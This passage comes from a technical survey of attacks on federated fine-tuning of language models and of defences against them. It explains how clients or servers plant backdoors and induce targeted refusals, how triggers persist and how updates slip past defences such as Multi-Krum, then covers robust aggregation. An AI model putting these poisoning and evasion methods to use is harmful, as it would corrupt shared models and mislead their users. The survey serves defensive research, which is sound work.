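| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 11.35 (4.19) | 34.32 (4.19) | 83.08 (4.18) | 72.69 (3.89) |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 12.31 (4.54) | 17.50 (4.85) | 82.12 (4.33) | 57.69 (4.39) |
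| WildChat, generated | 5.78 (4.40) | 13.27 (4.61) | 72.50 (4.13) | 62.12 (4.33) |

Data from the outside model worked best, producing safer models than the same federations trained without an attack. Data generated by the damaged model also helped repair it, though its helpfulness fell by as much as 0.41. The existing dataset helped least, especially with WildChat.

Ye and colleagues found that the repair also improved the safety of a WildChat model that nobody had attacked. Data from the outside model raised its MD-Judge score from 43 to 75 by giving it refusal training that the honest clients' data had lacked. In the test with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference after the repair, and MD-Judge scores ended between 82 and 88 with FedAvg or any of the six defences.

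Another advantage is that the server needs only the combined model. It can make the repair even if cryptography hides each client's update.

The repair usually reduced helpfulness slightly. On the unattacked WildChat model, repair with the outside model's data lowered MT-1 from 4.75 to 4.24. In a separate test in which half of each honest client's examples concerned programming, the repaired model solved 17.7 per cent of 164 coding problems, one more than the unattacked model, which solved 17.1 per cent. The repair's 500 training steps are a modest load for a server, but they are half as many as the 1,000 in the federated run, which had 100 rounds of ten steps.

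Li and colleagues tested a similar repair and found a larger loss of performance. Their attackers left after the first five rounds, by which time the models answered up to 57 per cent of harmful requests on one test set and 65 per cent on another. Several rounds of ordinary training by honest clients hardly changed this. Three clients with safety examples then took over for the last few rounds and brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent. But Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3 per cent of its accuracy on medical questions, the task it was learning, and 20 per cent on mathematics. The loss may have been larger because these clients had only safety examples, whereas Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary ones.

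Neither study measured how often a repaired model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model could often refuse such questions and still score well on every metric above.

Ye and colleagues did not test whether the repair removes the harmful behaviour or only hides it. They tested the repaired model with direct requests, but not with disguised ones or after further fine-tuning. Hiding seems more likely, because a repair that can restore refusals with 1,000 examples has probably changed when the model uses its harmful knowledge without erasing it. If so, someone with the model's weights could reverse the repair with a little more training. Every client in a federation has the weights, so the repair would mainly protect people who use the finished model through a service run by someone else. A federation that keeps training would also have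 to repeat the repair.

Later research on repair has mostly dealt with models that one customer fine-tunes. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that earlier methods tend to make the model less useful, need a lot of extra data or only partly correct the model. Another approach is to make refusals more durable before anyone else trains the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one such method, Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to keep refusing despite later changes. The server in a federation could do this before the first round, without access to any client's data.

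### Teaching a model to refuse ordinary requests

An attacker can also exploit safety training to make a model refuse questions that it should answer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) chose men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers as targets. For the first two, the malicious data contained refusals of harmless questions about the target and helpful answers to the same questions about other groups or parties. The model therefore learned to refuse because of the target rather than the question.

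Poisoned training examples could make a model discriminate against particular groups. In tests without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the training data for a medical chatbot, which then refused to answer 23 per cent of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian. A similarly poisoned system for screening job applicants rejected 27 per cent of suitable CVs from Stanford graduates, but only 2 per cent when the same CVs named another university.

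The federated experiment trained Llama-2-7B for 30 rounds across ten clients, each with 500 examples. Each honest client's data included just 15 refusals of harmful requests (3 per cent), but these raised the unattacked model's MD-Judge score from 38.5 to 95. With one malicious client, the shared model refused an average of 59 per cent of questions about the targets and fewer than 10 per cent of questions on other topics. When that client also changed its training objective to give the targeted examples more weight, the average refusal rate for questions about the targets rose to 66 per cent.

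With two malicious clients, the model refused 95 per cent of questions about the Democratic Party. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried four defences (Multi-Krum, FreqFed, Mesas and AlignIns), but the model still refused between 91 and 94 per cent. The MT-1 score remained close to the unattacked model's 4.23, and the MD-Judge score fell only from 95 to between 88 and 91, so neither score would have revealed the attack.

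They argue that refusals are hard to detect because they require only a small change to the model. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To raise the probability of some kind of answer from p to α, training must change the distribution by at least

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Suppose an attacker wants the model to give a particular response with a probability of 90 per cent. If that response is a refusal, and the model already refuses the question 1 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 3.8. For an answer that the model would give once in a million times, the minimum is about 12.1. The argument holds only if the model is likely enough to refuse to begin with. Al Mamun and colleagues also claim that refusal is easier to induce whenever the alternative requires changing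 the content of answers, but this does not follow if the model starts out very unlikely to refuse.

The formula concerns the model's answers, but defences examine its parameters, where Al Mamun and colleagues found that malicious updates lay closer to the previous round's shared model than honest ones did. Multi-Krum selects updates that lie close to most of the others, so it had little basis for rejecting them. A server might do better to look for suspiciously close updates, as with A Little Is Enough.

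Al Mamun and colleagues say that existing defences stop attacks that make a model answer harmful requests, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. However, Al Mamun and colleagues give no success rates for this comparison. Their clients also differed less from one another than Ye and colleagues' did, because all the honest ones drew on the same instruction dataset and included refusals. All ten clients took part in every round. Li and colleagues' results suggest such conditions can help a defence.

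A more direct test is to ask the finished model the same questions about different groups and compare how often it refuses. This does not require access to individual updates, but the tester has to guess which groups or topics an attacker might have chosen. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates also vary between groups in ordinary models, so a gap does not prove there was an attack.

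Nobody has shown that the server can repair a model after this attack. In a test without federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. Refusals on the four targets fell from about 90 per cent to between 19 and 27 per cent, but only after 150 passes through the data. Ye and colleagues' mixture might do better if its ordinary questions covered the targeted topic. Otherwise, it would reinforce refusal without training the model to answer the questions it had wrongly learned to refuse.

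## Backdoors planted by clients, by contaminated data or by the server

Al Mamun and colleagues taught a model to refuse questions about chosen topics but answer others normally. Their attack is a backdoor with the topic as its trigger. Other backdoors use a rare word, a common phrase or a type of question as the trigger, and can make the model give any answer the attacker wants, such as an insult or an advertisement.

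A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's answer, while normal accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. An evaluation needs both. For a backdoor meant to cause refusals, a model that refused every request would have a 100 per cent attack success rate, but its low normal accuracy would show that it also fails without the trigger. The success rate also needs a baseline from a model without the backdoor, since such a model sometimes gives the attacker's answer too.

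*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports attack success rate and normal accuracy for models that one party trained alone. The models labelled prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor made them label a hijacking attempt as harmless if it began with a citation of a particular internet standard. After training on 546 clean examples, the attack success rate was 1.7 per cent and normal accuracy was 95.7 per cent. Adding 25 poisoned examples raised the success rate to 100 per cent but left normal accuracy unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

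The average success rate also depended on the LoRA rank. With 25 poisoned examples, it was 53 per cent at rank 8 and 100 per cent at ranks 16 and 32, while normal accuracy hardly changed. Results from one rank may therefore not apply to another.

### Triggers split among several clients

A malicious client can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of its training examples and changing their answers. It can also enlarge its update, as in model replacement. In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack, in which several malicious clients each train on one part of the trigger and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extends this by giving each malicious client a different combination of parts. A four-part trigger has 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations, excluding the empty one and the complete trigger, so this version needs 14 malicious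 clients.

Researchers reported that splitting the trigger made backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. But they usually compared several attackers, each with part of the trigger, with a single attacker who had the whole trigger. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) added a comparison in which several attackers all use the whole trigger. Across 875 runs, adding attackers raised the average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.

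They also reproduced the original result. A hundred rounds after the attack, four attackers who each used one part of the trigger retained 8.5 points more attack success than one attacker who used the whole trigger. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

The triggers were small patches on images. Moving the parts of a split trigger from one corner of the image to all four made it work better than the whole trigger on three of the datasets.

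The model usually learned to respond to individual parts of the trigger, rather than to the combined trigger as originally intended. In models trained on parts, the best single part typically achieved 86 per cent of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore disable the whole trigger but leave some of its parts working. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that tested defences or other attacks against this one, and none checked the parts separately. All this evidence comes from image classifiers, so it does not show how a language model would respond to a trigger split into words.

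### Why backdoors fade after the attacker leaves

After the attacker leaves, the honest clients continue training and may unintentionally remove the backdoor, because their updates change some of the parameters it depends on. Suppose a backdoor raises one parameter from 0 to 1 and works while the value stays above 0.5. The backdoor fails after 10 rounds if honest updates lower the parameter by 0.05 per round, and after 500 rounds if they lower it by 0.001.

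Honest data can also contradict a backdoor directly. If the trigger is a common phrase, many clients have examples that pair it with an ordinary answer. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) therefore introduced edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that look easy to classify but rarely occur in training or test data. In one example, the model learns to label photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. Few honest clients have such photographs, so their training seldom corrects the mistake, and a standard accuracy test is unlikely to include them. The attack also works on text prediction and sentiment analysis.

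*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) makes backdoors last longer by choosing different parameters to train, instead of using rarer inputs. A small share of the parameters usually accounts for most of the norm of an honest update. The attacker finds the few per cent of parameters that changed most in the shared model's last update, and avoids changing them when training the backdoor. This works if honest clients keep changing the same parameters from one round to the next.

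*Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning* measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50 per cent after the attacker leaves. In the main experiment, a federation of 8,000 devices trained a small language model to predict the next word in Reddit comments. Ten devices took part in each round, and the server capped the norm of every update. In each of 40 rounds, one malicious device trained the model to complete certain phrases with insults. For three groups of phrases, ordinary backdoors lasted 11, 17 and 18 rounds, while those planted with Neurotoxin lasted 67, 70 and 54. Next-word accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

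Avoiding too many parameters makes the backdoor harder to learn. In an 80-round attack on one group of phrases, avoiding the top 1 per cent of parameters extended the backdoor's lifespan from 44 rounds to 131, but avoiding the top 45 per cent reduced it to 6. Neurotoxin was also more sensitive to noise, which affects all parameters, including those that honest clients leave alone. When the server added a little random noise to the model, the lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41 for Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 for the ordinary backdoor.

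Ordinary backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, and Neurotoxin did little to extend them. Zhang, Panda and colleagues concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. However, they attacked GPT-2 from the first round and the smaller model only after 2,000 rounds, so size was not the only difference.

More recent experiments, in which one party does all the training, suggest that backdoors in large models fade without disappearing. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a test on models trained to carry out software tasks. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate from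 100 per cent to 40 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49 per cent in one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, the rates were slightly higher, at 44 and 55 per cent. A backdoor designed to persist ended at 81 and 74 per cent.

A backdoor has no time to fade if the attacker takes part until the last round of federated training. Testing how long it persists requires removing the attacker and continuing to train. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of 19 studies of coordinated backdoors reported no such test, so the success rates in those 12 studies are not evidence of persistence.

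### Contaminated data on honest clients

Honest clients can unknowingly introduce a backdoor by collecting poisoned examples that an attacker has published online or contributed to a crowdsourced dataset. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a federation in which the server and every client follow the rules, but some of the clients' data contain a backdoor.

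Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions, using LoRA at rank 4 for 100 rounds. The clients' data all came from the same distribution. The trigger was either an ordinary adverb or a meaningless string of letters. When 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 92.8 to 99.5 per cent across the two models, two datasets and two types of trigger. When the poisoned data was spread evenly over the clients, poisoning 2 per cent of the data gave a success rate above 70 per cent, and poisoning 6 per cent raised it to about 95 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

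The backdoor was much weaker when few clients had poisoned data. At a fixed poisoning level of 10 per cent, its success rate was below 1 per cent with one affected client and above 60 per cent with four. Averaging across clients explains much of this, because it dilutes the backdoor's effect when it comes from one client but not when all ten contribute to it.

Zhao and colleagues measure this effect with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They take the mean update of the affected clients, subtract the mean update of the clean clients, and scale the result to length 1. This gives an estimated backdoor direction, v. They then split the server's combined update u into a part P that lies along v and a remainder at right angles to it:

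BSNR = ‖P‖² / ‖u − P‖²

For example, if P has length 3 and the remainder has length 4, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

During training, the ratio rises, peaks and then falls. At first, the model rarely gives the attacker's answer, so the poisoned examples produce large errors and hence large gradients. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples produce almost no error, and the affected clients' updates look like everyone else's. A low ratio late in training can therefore mean that the model has already learned the backdoor, so any defence that compares updates is most likely to work early on.

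The peak came earlier as more clients were affected. It also grew higher until about half the clients were affected, then became lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the measurement rather than to a weaker backdoor, because the mean of a few clean clients is a poor reference. They describe the growth up to one half as roughly proportional to the share of affected clients, ρ. Their definition suggests a steeper curve, because if each affected client adds the same push, the average push is proportional to ρ and its square is proportional to ρ². The model therefore explains the general pattern better than the exact numbers.

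A server could not use this ratio as a detector, because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected. It is also undefined when every client has poisoned data, since there are no clean clients for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences against contaminated data. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate close to zero while fewer than half the clients were affected, and lowered normal accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent. FreqFed looks for unusual updates by analysing their frequency components. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before aggregating, gave little protection whatever the share of affected clients. All three failed once most clients were affected. Zhao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against contaminated data, which is bleaker than their results for Krum and FreqFed.

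Krum and FreqFed assume that the majority's updates are normal, so they failed once most clients had poisoned data and the majority's updates contained the backdoor. This could happen in practice if many clients downloaded the same contaminated public dataset. The defences' successes when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data may not carry over to clients whose data differ.

### Backdoors added by the server

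The server can plant a backdoor more directly, by changing the shared model after combining the updates. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider a server that runs the training correctly, then fine-tunes the final model to recommend a particular business whenever users ask a certain kind of question. For example, a medical chatbot asked for a clinic could give a helpful answer that also promotes the attacker's clinic.

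The server has no access to the clients' data, so they found it difficult to add the backdoor without harming the model. They compared several sources of training data for the attack on a Llama-3.1-8B model that four clients had trained to answer medical questions. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

| Data used to plant the backdoor | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Attack success rate |
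|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | – | – |
| Questions and answers from another language model | 4.67 | 4.24 | 93% |
| A public medical dataset | 5.75 | 5.35 | 32% |
| The clients' own data | 7.47 | 6.13 | 95% |
| Text based on words recovered from updates | 7.41 | 6.02 | 95% |

The last row shows the attack that Zhu and colleagues propose. The server uses a client's update to estimate which words occurred in its training text, without needing to recover whole sentences, then has another language model write realistic questions and answers around those words. In tests on medical and mental health questions, processing 5 per cent of the updates gave success rates of 90 to 100 per cent. The lower scores with the trigger are partly due to the marking criteria, which penalise promotional content.

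They conclude that such an attack fundamentally requires information specific to the clients, but they did not test the obvious alternative of having the server prompt the trained model, which it already has, to generate the examples. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they used a damaged model to generate data for its own repair. Examples generated this way might match the model's normal answers without any information from individual updates.

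The experiments used four to six clients and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main LoRA tests used ranks of 512 and 1,024, far above the rank of 4 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues say lower ranks were hard to train, although other researchers have trained federations at ranks of 4 and 8. Rank matters because a low-rank update reveals fewer independent directions from which to recover words. At rank 512, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only 72 to 75 per cent of the time.

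Defences such as Krum cannot stop this attack because they only inspect what clients send, and the server that runs them can add its backdoor afterwards. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, did not stop it either. With so few clients, the sum still contained enough information for the attack to succeed in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. Hiding the updates also does not prevent the server from changing the final model.

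Zhu and colleagues also had clients add a small amount of noise to their updates. The attack still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, even though the noise cut the unattacked model's score from 7.69 to 3.69.

Clients can check the model they receive. In two tests, the final change to the model was 2.4 and 2.9 times as large as the average change in earlier rounds, so a client that kept the earlier models could have noticed it. But a server that expected this check could limit the size of its change. Cryptographic protocols that let clients verify the aggregation are a stronger solution, though they still require a lot of resources for models with billions of parameters.

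Clients can also fine-tune the final model on their own clean data before using it. In a medical test, this reduced the attack success rate from 95 per cent to 80 per cent after 20 steps, 42 per cent after 40 and 8 per cent after 100. Each step used five examples. Fine-tuning protects only people who use the client's corrected copy, because the server's copy still has the backdoor.

### Training without a server

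Participants can avoid a malicious server by exchanging updates directly. In decentralised training, each participant trains its own copy of the model, sends it to a few neighbours in a network, and averages it with the copies it receives. No single party can then change everyone's model, but no party can compare all the updates either, and a backdoor can still spread from neighbour to neighbour.

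In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 participants, each with three neighbours, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B with LoRA at rank 8 for 24 rounds. One attacker ignored the models its neighbours sent and trained its own to refuse any request containing a trigger word. The backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours reached 48 to 63 per cent, although they had no poisoned data. In one setting, the rate stayed near normal for the first 12 rounds and then climbed sharply, so testing only early in training would have missed the backdoor.

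*DBA-DFL* (2025) describes an attack that divides such a network into clusters and splits the backdoor trigger among the attackers in each cluster.

Biswas and colleagues propose CHORUS, a defence that tests how a neighbour's model behaves instead of comparing its parameters with those of other models. A participant rejects the model if it fails either of two tests.

The first test uses a prompt with several example questions and answers, including one in which a made-up trigger word leads to a refusal. The model then gets a new question containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the example refusal far more often than a clean model, even though the tester does not know the real trigger. The participants that received the model share their results and reject it if most of them saw refusals on more than a quarter of their prompts.

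The other test checks for a memorised refusal. The participants collect sentences that the suspect model often produces and measure how much more likely each becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. The increase is large for a clean model but small for a model trained to produce the sentence, because that model was already likely to produce it. Each participant divides the change for the suspect model by the change for its own model and rejects the suspect model if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the changes were −0.08 and 1.07 on a logarithmic scale, giving a ratio of about −0.07. Across thousands of measurements, attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024, and honest participants' ratios never fell below 0.110.

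In an experiment with Llama-2, the two tests missed about 10 and 8 per cent of the attacker's models when used alone, and none when used together. The copying test became weaker as the attacker's model memorised its refusal, while the memorisation test needed a few rounds to collect sentences. With both tests, the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2 per cent, about the same as if the neighbours had known who the attacker was. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest models.

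Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, a central-server defence that looks for updates with unusual directions or signs. Their adapted version of AlignIns rejected 34 to 37 per cent of honest models and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. It had only three neighbours' models to compare and rejected any more than one standard deviation from the median, so it rejected at least one in almost every round. A looser limit might have rejected fewer honest models.

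CHORUS made training three to four times slower, mainly because each participant had to generate text with its neighbours' models. It also assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. The experiments with two and three attackers did not test this assumption, because no honest participant had more than one malicious neighbour.

An attacker who knew about the copying test trained its model to pass it. By round 15, all three neighbours' scores were below the rejection limit, but the memorisation test still flagged the model. The experiments did not include an attacker who trained against both tests, and they covered only backdoors that produce a fixed refusal. CHORUS might not detect a backdoor whose responses vary in wording or one that, like the server's advertisements, adds a recommendation to an otherwise normal answer.

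## Aggregation rules that limit the influence of bad updates

A federation's server can limit the damage from malicious clients by using a robust aggregation rule instead of averaging the clients' updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single attacker who knows the other clients' updates can set any weighted average of the updates to any value.

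Suppose five clients each send a one-number update: 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10. The client that sends 10 is malicious. The honest clients' average is about 1.09, but the average of all five is 2.87, and the attacker could push it higher by sending a larger number. A robust rule should give a result near 1.09 even though the server doesn't know which client is malicious.

### Krum and m-Krum

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. If there are n clients and the server allows for up to f attackers, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total.

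With five clients and one assumed attacker, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its two nearest neighbours. For 1.0, the neighbours are 0.95 and 1.1, so the total is 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. The other totals are 0.025 for 0.95, 0.0325 for 1.1, 0.13 for 1.3 and 154.9 for 10, so Krum picks 1.0, which has the lowest total.

Counting only the nearest neighbours matters because attackers can work together. Suppose one attacker sends 100 and another sends 20.87, which is the average of all six updates. The average always has the lowest total squared distance to all the updates, so a rule that counted the distances to every client's update would pick 20.87.

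Krum's guarantee requires that there be more than 2f + 2 clients, where f is the number of attackers, and that honest gradients be drawn independently from the same distribution. It also limits how noisy those gradients can be. For ten clients and two attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest gradient's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce this noise, but the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Attackers can then use the noise to bias Krum's choice.

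Krum also discards every update but one, so it usually misses the honest average even when nobody attacks. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's error relative to the geometric median (defined below) is "unbounded". This does not mean the error itself is large. The proof divides Krum's error by the size of the region where the correct answer could lie, and without bad updates that region is a single point, so even a tiny error gives an infinite ratio.

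Blanchard and colleagues' m-Krum averages m client updates, whereas Krum keeps only one. The server picks an update with Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats until it has m updates to average. With n clients and f attackers, the proof requires f < (n − m)/2 − 1, so m can be at most 3 when there are ten clients and two attackers.

Most practitioners use a simpler version, Multi-Krum, which calculates the totals once and averages the m updates with the lowest totals. In the example, averaging the lowest four gives exactly the honest average. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version was safe. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof that it is robust, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related guarantee for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum,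 which works as long as fewer than half of the participants are attackers.

### Medians and trimmed means

A server can also treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients, which is 1.1 in the example. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.13. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of the share of attackers, because the server has to drop at least that share from each end.

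Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean for clients whose data come from the same distribution. The median's guarantee requires gradients that are not too skewed, and the trimmed mean's requires that extreme values be rare. In one test, 40 clients, two of which had wrongly labelled data, trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits. The wrong labels cut accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent under averaging, but accuracy was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean.

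The median and the trimmed mean can both fail without any attacker if clients have different data. Suppose three honest clients each change a different parameter, and their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median for every parameter is 0, so the model learns nothing. The trimmed mean is also 0 if it drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter.

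The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the clients' models, Σ αₖ‖z − wₖ‖, where αₖ is client k's weight. The distances are not squared, so a client's influence on z does not grow with its distance. For single numbers with equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the median stays at 1.1 if the attacker sends 10,000 instead of 10.

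*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced RFA, which approximates the geometric median of the clients' updates without showing the server any single update. The server sends out a guess, each client gives its update less weight the further it is from the guess, and secure aggregation returns the new weighted average. Three repetitions are usually enough, which triples the communication. For Llama-2-7B, that means about 100 megabytes per client with LoRA and about 40 gigabytes for the full model.

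The weights are a weakness because the clients calculate them. RFA tolerates clients that send bad models but assumes that they report their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that no method built only from secure averages can withstand clients that also cheat on their weights.

RFA's error bound also depends on the most unusual honest client. If attackers hold 20 per cent of the aggregation weight, the aggregated model can lie up to 2.7 times as far from any chosen reference point as the farthest honest model does, and if they hold 40 per cent, up to 6 times as far. In Pillutla and colleagues' experiments, RFA kept learning when attackers sent updates designed to reverse the average, an attack that usually made FedAvg diverge. But RFA did no better than FedAvg when clients trained neural networks, including a small Shakespeare text model, on corrupted data.

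### Reducing the weight of similar clients

An attacker who can join under many names may outnumber the honest clients, which defeats any rule that relies on an honest majority. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrated the problem with ten honest clients who each held images of one digit. Two malicious clients labelled 1s as 7s, and the final model misclassified 96 per cent of 1s as 7s.

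FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to another client's. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which ignores length. This works only if honest clients differ from one another and the server can see each client's update.

FoolsGold therefore benefits from non-IID data, unlike the rules above. When honest clients have similar data, it may reduce their weight as well. It can also miss a lone attacker, because no other attacker sends similar updates, and multiple attackers whose updates point in different directions.

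### Capping updates and adding noise

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit M and leaves its direction unchanged:

Δ → Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

In the example, clipping with M = 1.5 reduces the attacker's 10 to 1.5, and the average is 1.17. If the attacker sends −10 instead, the average falls to 0.57, while the median would be 1.0. Clipped updates still count towards the average, so with equal weights, f attackers can move the model by up to fM/n in every round.

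Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In each round, one of the 30 clients tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. This client knew the clipping limit and kept its update below it. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker could probably design a more effective update within the limit.

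Clipping was less effective on text than on images. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90 to 26 per cent on small photographs, but left three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments at 60 to 70 per cent. Adding noise lowered two of these rates only to 57 and 55 per cent. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

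In CRFL, the server clips the combined model instead of the individual updates, and adds noise to its parameters in every round. The finished model makes each prediction by taking a vote among randomly perturbed copies of itself, a technique called randomised smoothing. Zhang and colleagues describe CRFL as the first defence to certify that a backdoor cannot change a prediction, though the certificate covers only backdoors below a certain size. Voting is better suited to choosing a label than to writing text, and running many copies of a large language model for every answer would take a lot of computation.

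### Comparing clients with the server's own data

FLTrust requires the server to have a small, clean dataset. The server trains on it to produce its own update g₀, then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server gives a score of zero to any update that points away from its own update, g₀. It rescales the others to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the scores as weights. If g₀ is 1.0 in the example, all five updates point the same way as g₀, so each becomes 1.0 and the attacker has no effect. An update of −10 would score zero.

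The server doesn't need a majority of honest clients, but its dataset has to represent what the clients are learning. If the dataset contains general questions and an honest client trains on rare legal documents, the server's and client's updates may be almost at right angles, so the client's update gets little or no weight. Building a representative dataset may also be difficult when the clients joined a federation to avoid sharing their data.

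The table compares how many attackers each rule tolerates, provided that its other assumptions hold.

| Rule | Result in the example | Attackers tolerated among n clients | Maximum with ten equal clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.87 | None | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | f < n/2 − 1 | 3 |
| m-Krum | – | f < (n − m)/2 − 1 | 2 if m = 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | No more than the number dropped from each end | 4 |
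| RFA | 1.1 | Less than half of the total weight | 4 |
| FoolsGold | – | No fixed limit | – |
| Norm clipping | 1.17 if M = 1.5 | No fixed limit, but harm grows with each attacker | – |
| CRFL | – | Fewer than half | 4 |
| FLTrust | 1.0 if g₀ = 1.0 | No fixed limit | – |

Zhang and colleagues also list an honest majority as a condition for FoolsGold and norm clipping. But Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for any number of attackers, and the clipping formula has no honest-majority threshold.

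### Why differences between honest clients limit every rule

Suppose that eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1, and that at most two of the ten are malicious. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest average is 0. If the 1s came from honest clients with unusual data and the attackers sent two of the 0s, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so no rule can return the honest average in both cases.

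Bareilles and colleagues show that, for any rule with a finite error guarantee, the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. In the second case above, the variance is 0.1875 and a rule that returns 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. This is one third of the variance, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 2/(10 − 4).

The limit rises steeply as attackers approach half of the clients. With four attackers among ten clients, the factor is 2. With one attacker among three laboratories, it is 1, so the server cannot guarantee a better result than it would get by copying one honest laboratory and ignoring the other. Krum's original condition requires at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, which rules out a federation of three.

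More data per client reduces only some of the variance. Yin and colleagues proved that attackers cause some unavoidable error even when all clients draw from the same distribution, but this error halves when every client has four times as many examples. Variance from non-IID data remains no matter how many examples each client has.

Actual rules have looser guarantees than this minimum. For ten clients, two of them attackers, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put Krum's worst-case factor between 1 and 7.8. That upper limit is slightly better than the 8 given in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). For Multi-Krum averaging eight updates, the range is 1.3 to 4.4. The ranges overlap, so the theory does not establish which rule is better here, although Multi-Krum usually does better in experiments.

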